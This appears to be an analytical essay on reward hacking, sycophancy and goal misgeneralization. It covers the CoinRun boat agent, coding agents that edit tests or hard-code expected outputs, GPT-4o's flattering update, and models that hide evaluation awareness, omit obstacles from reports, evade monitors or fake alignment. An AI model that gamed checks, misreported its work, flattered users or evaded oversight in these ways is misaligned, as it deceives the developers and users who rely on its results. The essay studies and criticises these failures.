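People wrote the rules that sent Cruise's and Waymo's cars the wrong way, whereas developers who train a system by reward write a score. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for finishing it. The researchers wrote in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

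In the formula K, S ⊢ R, the researchers' domain assumption (K) was that a high score goes along with finishing. This was probably true of human players, because they wanted to finish, but the agent's training rewarded only the score. DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, which designers give for intermediate steps to make a goal easier to learn, and pointed out that such a reward can change which behaviour is best.

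### When a reward can be hacked

Researchers call a score a proxy if it stands in for something harder to measure, the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined formally when a proxy could lead a system astray. Their definition compares policies. A policy fixes what a system does in each situation, or how likely it is to take each action if it acts partly at random. Let J_proxy and J_true be the average proxy reward and the average true reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies A and B such that

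J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

With a misspecified reward, a change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on 100 programming tasks. The developer wants the tasks solved but rewards the model for each task on which its code passes the tests.

| Policy | Tasks whose tests pass (proxy) | Tasks solved (true reward) |
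|---|---|---|
| A: writes a real solution or fails | 60 | 60 |
| B: often writes code that fits only the tested cases | 95 | 40 |

B has 35 more passes than A but solves 20 fewer tasks, so the pair is hackable. B solves fewer because it also takes the shortcut on some tasks that it could have solved.

A proxy can leave things out without ranking a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If only the attic is rewarded, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its true reward is lower.

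Such harmless omissions are rare once a system can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The programming example can show why if B is changed to fake only the tasks it can't solve. B still passes the tests on 95 tasks but now solves 60, as many as A. A third policy, C, does nothing and scores zero on both counts. No switch among these three policies raises the passes and lowers the solutions, so the proxy looks safe. But a system that acts like B on a random 90% of tasks and like C on the rest passes the tests on 85.5 tasks and solves 54 on average, which gives it a higher proxy and a lower true reward than A.

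Any mixture with more than about 63% of B would do the same, as long as it contains some of C. The proof relies on such a range of mixtures, which exists whenever the two rewards space the policies out differently. Limiting the system to policies that score close to the maximum does not help, because that set still contains a continuous range of mixtures. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies, by contrast, always has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same value. A, B and C on their own are an example, because the proxy reward is higher for B than for A, while the true reward is the same for both.

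Skalse and colleagues thought the definition arguably too strict, since it counts a reversal between two policies even if training would never reach either of them. They stressed that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided it in practice with some care. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a less strict definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. In the table above, B hacks the reward if the base policy solves 60 tasks, but counts as an improvement if the base policy solves 30, even though B presents 55 unsolved tasks as finished.

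### More capable agents, worse results

Experiments can test whether a system finds the gap in a hackable reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments on nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a different measure of the same idea, such as traffic speed instead of commute time. One measured speed in too small an area, only near the point where cars join a highway.

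| Environment | What the true reward measured | Proxies tried | Proxies that led to a lower true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Short commutes and little acceleration | 4 | 3 |
| COVID-19 restrictions | Balance of economic, health and political costs | 2 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | Points, with smooth movement | 2 | 0 |
| Insulin doses for diabetes | Cost of treatment, including hospital visits | 1 | 1 |

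Pan and colleagues made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their models, but also by training them for longer, giving them finer control over their actions or giving them better observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of the five cases where this happened, the true reward dropped suddenly once the model passed a certain size.

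The clearest of these cases involved cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models let their car merge, which slowed the traffic behind it a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the highway than were trying to join it, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car were stuck. The assumption that faster traffic means shorter commutes was adequate for the way smaller models drove, so a designer who had tested the proxy only on those models would have found little wrong with it.

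Checking that the proxy and true rewards were correlated would not have been enough either. They were strongly correlated in most of the environments, and the agents still hacked the proxy.

Whether two of the five bad cases are bad depends on whose requirement counts. In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger model restricted people earlier, which kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored it worse because early restrictions might be unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, the larger model gave patients safer but more expensive treatment, and the true reward was cost. Many doctors would call the supposedly faulty proxy the better objective. The three traffic cases are better evidence of agents defeating the purpose of a reward. The five cases also leave out some hacking that Pan and colleagues found in the game, where some agents exploited a simulator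 bug that kept the plane still at the start of a level. These agents earned a high proxy reward for staying alive without shooting.

### Tests as the reward for code

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers often train such agents on bugs from real projects. The agent receives a copy of the project and a description of the bug, and its reward depends on whether its changes pass tests it has not seen. This method works at large scale because nobody has to read the code.

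A faked fix can pass the tests, and it then earns the same reward as a correct one. If the agent can't find a correct fix, admitting this earns nothing, while a fake that passes earns the full reward, so the objective is misspecified.

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that leading models were cheating on its tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, models interfered with how the scoring program measured time. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) cited this report in *ImpossibleBench* and designed a cleaner measurement. They altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written task. In one version, a single test expected a wrong answer, and in the second, two tests expected different answers to the same question. They told the agents to give the written task priority and to stop and explain if a test was flawed,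 so an agent that passed must have broken its instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test was wrong, and on 54% when two tests conflicted. It passed only 2.9% of self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong test. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote code that gave the expected answer only in the tested cases. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than an older one.

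These rates measure how agents behave when no honest solution can pass, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on ordinary work. It is also not always clear whether a model meant to get round the task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task and cited compatibility with older versions as the reason. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

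### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

Cheating also affects how well researchers can measure a model's abilities. METR summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies, and detected a higher rate of it than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer to a task.

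The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although they all come from the same evaluation. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats a copied answer as a solved problem. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

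METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a November METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

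### What later tests found

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked its reward on a set of competition mathematics problems, while an automatic check flagged most runs on another benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classified 57% of the decisions on final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for one type of task and 16.3% for another. Part of the difference comes from how the judges defined reward hacking. On the second type, agents frequently read the answers they were meant to predict, but the judges counted this only if the final solution used those answers.

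Gui built an environment in which the answer could not leak, but nearly every model still tried to obtain it, mostly on the hardest problems. This fits the incentive to fake only what one can't solve. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that had been easier before they were altered. The two results are compatible, because every altered task was impossible to solve honestly, and agents may need to understand a project before they can fake a fix to it.

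Models also differ considerably in how often they take shortcuts. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures this with a test called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, and Grok had the highest at 78%. The security company Gray Swan also ranked Grok near the bottom but reported much lower rates for the best models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Gray Swan's rates as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

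The two rankings agree about Claude and Grok but perhaps not about OpenAI. If CheatBench's list included OpenAI's models, they scored 39% or worse there, while in Gray Swan's tests OpenAI had the four lowest rates. Different model versions or kinds of task could explain this. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. Gray Swan also developed 12 of its newer tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

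OpenAI also reports progress. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, had gone beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the result agrees with Gray Swan's low rate for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

But a low cheating rate may mean either that a model has stopped cheating or that it cheats less when it recognizes a test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These findings are a reason to want evidence from ordinary use, though they don't show that the model's low cheating rate is misleading.

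### Where the error enters

The training of a coding agent can be set out in the same form as the accidents:

- R: the software does what the bug report asks for.
- S: after the agent's changes, the tests pass.
- K: changes that make the tests pass have also fixed the bug.

The agent satisfies S, but S does not ensure R because K is false. K is a reasonable belief about programmers who are trying to fix the bug, since a person who wants a working program will seldom write one that works only on the tested inputs, but it is false of code in general. The error is therefore a requirements flaw, similar to the reuse of Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5, where engineers relied on an assumption that had been true for Ariane 4. In training, the system also adjusts to the score, so its behaviour tends to move towards the cases where the assumption fails.

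ImpossibleBench complicates this because the agents had two specifications, the written task and the tests. In one version, two tests conflict. K and S must not contain that kind of inconsistency, because no legitimate program can return two different results for the same input. The instructions gave the written task priority over the tests, so an agent that passed the tests anyway had departed from a correct specification, which looks like an implementation error.

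Both classifications can be right, because they describe different stages. During training, the specification is whatever earns the reward. When someone uses the finished model, the specification is the instruction they give it. A flaw in the training specification can lead the model to depart from the user's instruction. On this account, the model does so because its training objective rewarded passing tests by any means.

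The link between the two stages is an inference, since the studies observed finished models and the models' developers have not published the rewards they used. Gui argued that the behaviour is a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer was available. That would explain why they search for an answer that isn't there, but so would a general tendency to try everything when stuck. Comparing models trained with and without access to the answers would help decide between these explanations.

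### What repairing the tests achieves

When a developer finds a gap in the tests, closing it usually stops agents from exploiting that gap. Zhong and colleagues tried several changes to the tests and the agents' instructions.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the agent | Falls almost to zero | Agents solve fewer |
| Let the agent read the tests but not edit them | Stops edits but not other methods | Better than with hidden tests |
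| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1% on puzzles with conflicting tests, and from 66% to 54% on real projects | No significant change on puzzles |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Small loss |

Unlike the others, the last change repairs the objective by giving the agent an acceptable way to end a task it can't do, where otherwise it could only fail or cheat. The original instructions already told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, but the set-up kept returning failed attempts to them for a fixed number of turns, so stopping did not end the task.

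Instructions help less reliably than the puzzle result suggests. *BAITBENCH* found that prompts asking for valid work did not consistently reduce reward hacking, and on real projects GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks under the strictest wording.

Better tests are still a proxy for the true reward. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a proxy is hackable over the set of all policies unless it ranks every policy as the true reward does, and no finite set of tests is likely to achieve that. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee, that optimizing a reward repaired by its method does not give a worse true result than a reference policy. This rules out hacking in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*, though a system could still meet that standard while faking some of its work. Skalse and colleagues recommended using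 a learned reward only to train a policy in a safe setting and then validating the policy before deployment. Validation here means judging the behaviour itself, because checking the score again would only repeat a test the system has already passed.

Repairing the tests changes what future training rewards, but developers still have to retrain a model that has already learned to look for shortcuts. The models in Gui's environment kept searching for shortcuts even though there were none. Anthropic has studied what else a model may learn when its training has rewarded cheating.

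Developers also have to notice a gap before they can close it. When Zhong and colleagues had language models review the agents' work for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on real projects, where the code is more complex. Developers who penalize the cheating that such a monitor catches are assuming that the work it passes is honest. The resulting objective still rewards undetected cheating more than honest failure, so it is misspecified in the same way as the original tests. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that developers may already be training models to evade monitors without meaning to.

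METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since penalizing a model for what it writes there might teach it to hide its intentions. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

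## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a training signal that favoured agreement

A chatbot's reward comes partly from people's approval, and people sometimes approve of flattery, so a chatbot can earn reward by flattering them, much as a coding agent can earn it with a fake solution that passes the tests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised and agreed with users so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need correction or a candid opinion.

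OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin" on his blog on 30 April. Two days later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the training, the tests and the decision to launch. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account differs from the company's in places.

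### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

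Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company has not published the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.60, while users' approval gives them 0.40 and 0.90. If w is the share of the weight that goes to approval, the reward is

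r = (1 − w) × primary + w × approval

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If two changes each moved 15% of the weight to approval, a developer who tested them separately would find that the candid answer still scored higher, but with both in place the flattering answer would score higher.

### The decision to release

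OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions before users see it, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their ratings and usage with other people's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had built many candidates for the update, and one later called HH stood out in these tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

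OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch, a step it calls a "vibe check". In this case, some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

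The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a manager could easily record a complaint about gushing praise as a complaint about tone. But OpenAI had an interest in describing the problem as hard to see, and several employees independently told the reporters otherwise. In both accounts, OpenAI had favourable numbers but doubts from its testers, and it launched the update because users in the A/B tests liked the model. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

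### Five days in April

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as expected, and late that night changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full return to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
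| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. One of them proposed, as a joke, to open a cafe serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot called the plan promising. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger users' mental health.

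OpenAI did not estimate how many people the update had harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody else had, and the crises continued through the summer.

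Returning to an earlier version did not end the problem either. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but the reporters identified it as GG, an update from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### A rule that no release test measured

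OpenAI had already published guidance against sycophancy. It announced a major revision of its Model Spec on 12 February in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quoted the new guidance that a model should act as "a firm sounding board" for ideas rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The edition that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the GPT-4o update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. In one example, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku that lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. An answer that praises the poem without mentioning this breaks the rule.

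OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company was researching related matters, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this research part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

On Mars Polar Lander, the 40-metre rule was in the system requirements but was missing from the software requirements and the tests. OpenAI's rule against flattery may have been part of training, because the reward signals covered adherence to the Model Spec, but the release tests did not check for flattery. Unlike the lander's engineers, OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong before the update's release.

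### A wrong objective or a wrong decision

One explanation of the episode is that OpenAI trained the model on the wrong objective, using approval as a stand-in for benefit. In the form used for the accidents:

- R: ChatGPT's answers help the people who use it.
- S: the answers score well on the weighted reward signals, including users' thumbs-up.
- K: answers that users approve of are answers that help them.

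The other explanation is that the objective was sound, as the Model Spec shows, and managers overruled it by releasing the model against their testers' advice.

There is good evidence that K can fail. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The study measured stated intentions, and an apology isn't always the right outcome, but a thumbs-up from these participants would have rewarded advice that made them less willing to reconcile.

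*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bias is smaller than this. It measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three sets of human ratings. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in ratings from the public website Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in a set designed to represent diverse values. Ratings from ChatGPT's buttons probably resemble those from Chatbot Arena more, since in both cases people judge answers to their own questions.

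People also seem to like sycophancy only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions to make, such as how to invest money, with or without advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but its advice still made participants' answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Participants found a chatbot prompted to be especially sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result if people like some validation but dislike too much of it. Some of OpenAI's users complained about HH at once, although users in the A/B tests had preferred it.

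Even a slight preference for flattery can matter once a model is trained on it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, which is a form of reward hacking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI's teams looked for the cause, they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Several facts favour the other explanation. The rule against flattery was ten weeks old, the primary reward signal had restrained the behaviour, and testers had objected. If OpenAI had listened to the testers, it would not have released HH to the public. But HH would have been just as sycophantic, because the behaviour came from training. The Model Spec was a sound statement of R, but the training objective, S, was the weighted mix of signals, and the update had changed it. GG is further evidence of this,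 since it was too sycophantic a month earlier and the reporters mention no dispute over its release.

The release decision also relied on user approval. The A/B tests measured whether users liked the answers and came back, which is close to what the thumbs signal had rewarded, so they could not reveal the gap between approval and benefit. The testers' judgement was the only check that did not depend on approval, and managers gave it less weight than the A/B results. The error was therefore mainly a requirements flaw in the training objective, and the release decision was a validation failure that repeated it.

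This explanation relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis, which the company called preliminary. Neither of its accounts reports a comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal. Ratings are also not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt before any training on feedback, but the tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objected came largely from the later stages.

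### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its tests of adherence to the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce small updates. It had given little notice of this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

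These measures address the release decision and the missing test more directly than the reward. For the reward, OpenAI said it would revise how it collected feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than a reaction given seconds after reading an answer, because people have had time to find out whether the advice worked. But it still measures approval, and the people who became most attached to ChatGPT might well have reported being satisfied.

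Commercial pressure also continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Whether sycophancy has declined

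Outside tests found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, and an MIT laboratory found it much improved in simulated crises. These tests covered the most dangerous conversations, but broader measurements show no steady decline in sycophancy.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to another 54 models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend among models released since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found average sycophancy scores of 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48 across three generations of Google's Gemini, so the newest scored about the same as the oldest.

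*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on choices between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. Parikh compared a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") with a request for confirmation ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). When asked for confirmation, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Newer models resisted these requests in five of the six model families he compared. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often, by 24 points on average. Parikh warned that if developers had trained models against requests ending in "right?", a fixed test would make the problem look solved. Closing a gap in a coding agent's tests has the same limitation.

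Most published tests also stop after one reply. *FIGS* (2026) ran longer conversations with eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic, with 94% of the failures coming after the first reply. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but also made them more likely to withhold validation that the user deserved. The share of scenarios in which this happened rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly found that models that gave way less to users also tended to revise their answers less when a reliable source contradicted them. A falling sycophancy score could therefore mean that a model has become less responsive to valid corrections.

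Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem by counting agreement as a failure only where the user's claim needed correction. They also tested OpenAI's 2025 suspicion that memory of a user can make sycophancy worse. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

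## CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

In the boat race, the coding tasks and the GPT-4o update, the training objective rewarded something its designers did not want. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers rewarded an agent only for getting a coin, which was what they wanted it to do. But the trained agent ran past the coin in many levels where the researchers had moved it.

### The coin at the end of the level

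*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. A program generates the levels, which vary in difficulty and obstacles. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. A level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else was worth any. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave consistent results.

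| Level | Agent that goes for the coin | Agent that goes for the end of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the end | 10 points | 10 points |
| Test: coin somewhere else | 10 points | 0, unless it hits the coin on the way |

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, stated the condition formally. Let R be the intended reward, R′ some other reward, π the agent's behaviour, and π_R and π_R′ the behaviour that would earn the most R or the most R′. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is an R′ such that

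in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in new situations: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ is not close to π_R

In CoinRun, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the end.

Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish agents that pursue the wrong goal from agents that break down. For a given route through a small grid, they calculated the probability that it came from an agent heading for some goal rather than from a fixed set of reactions with no goal. They checked the method on routes of each type that they had constructed. The probability was 0.9999 for a route to the goal's former location and 0.067 for an agent that knew only one path and wandered at random elsewhere. They acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

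### What the agent had learned

The standard agent in Armstrong and colleagues' replication got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which looks like partial success. But a policy that only moved right, choosing at random between running and jumping, got it in 55.50%. The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance with so many levels. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent was probably just better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (Their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.)

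In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in the test levels. Their agents earned almost the same average reward as before, so the agents had mostly been hitting the coin by accident on the way to the end of the level.

The agent could have learned either to move right or to go to the wall where the coin usually lay. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. This type of agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall and did not change significantly when a coin was visible, so the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

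Varying the coin's position in training was a simple remedy that left the reward unchanged. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), agents went for it much more often in the test levels, and random placement in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each training level, after which their agents found coins placed anywhere.

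Variety worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a small area around the corner, the agent still relied on location. It stopped doing so only when the area was quite large.

### An agent that follows the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues' strongest example is harder to dismiss than CoinRun because its agent came from a separate research project that was not designed to produce the failure. CoinRun's designers can object that nobody would train a coin-collecting agent on levels with the coin always in the same place.

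The agent moved through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order if the bot disappeared. With this strategy, the agent usually got the order right on the first try.

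For the test, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, collecting repeated penalties and scoring far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and try another order. When the researchers instead turned its view of the world upside down, the agent got stuck in one place and was penalized much less. Langosco and colleagues likewise treated goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure because a competent agent with the wrong goal can reach states that an incompetent one would never reach.

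Shah and colleagues wrote that there was "no reward misspecification" here. This is true of the reward, but training also included a score for predicting where the partner was. Although nothing rewarded the agent for following the partner, the prediction score favored making the partner's position prominent in the agent's processing. If the training objective includes every score that shapes the system, it was not quite as neutral as the reward alone suggests.

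### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

It is harder to tell whether the reward was right with language models. Shah and colleagues offered InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human ratings, as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Raters may have seen few harmful requests, in which case a model that always gave informative answers would have scored as well in training as one that was both helpful and harmless. But raters had been told to put helpfulness first during training, and if they preferred the harmful answers, the reward was misspecified. The failure can't be classified without knowing which answers they preferred, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that they had been inconsistent.

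Both failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. In November 2025, Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned with their developers (Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). The misspecified reward explains the cheating but not the sabotage, which was not needed to pass a coding test. An OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also found some wider misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on examples of cheating.

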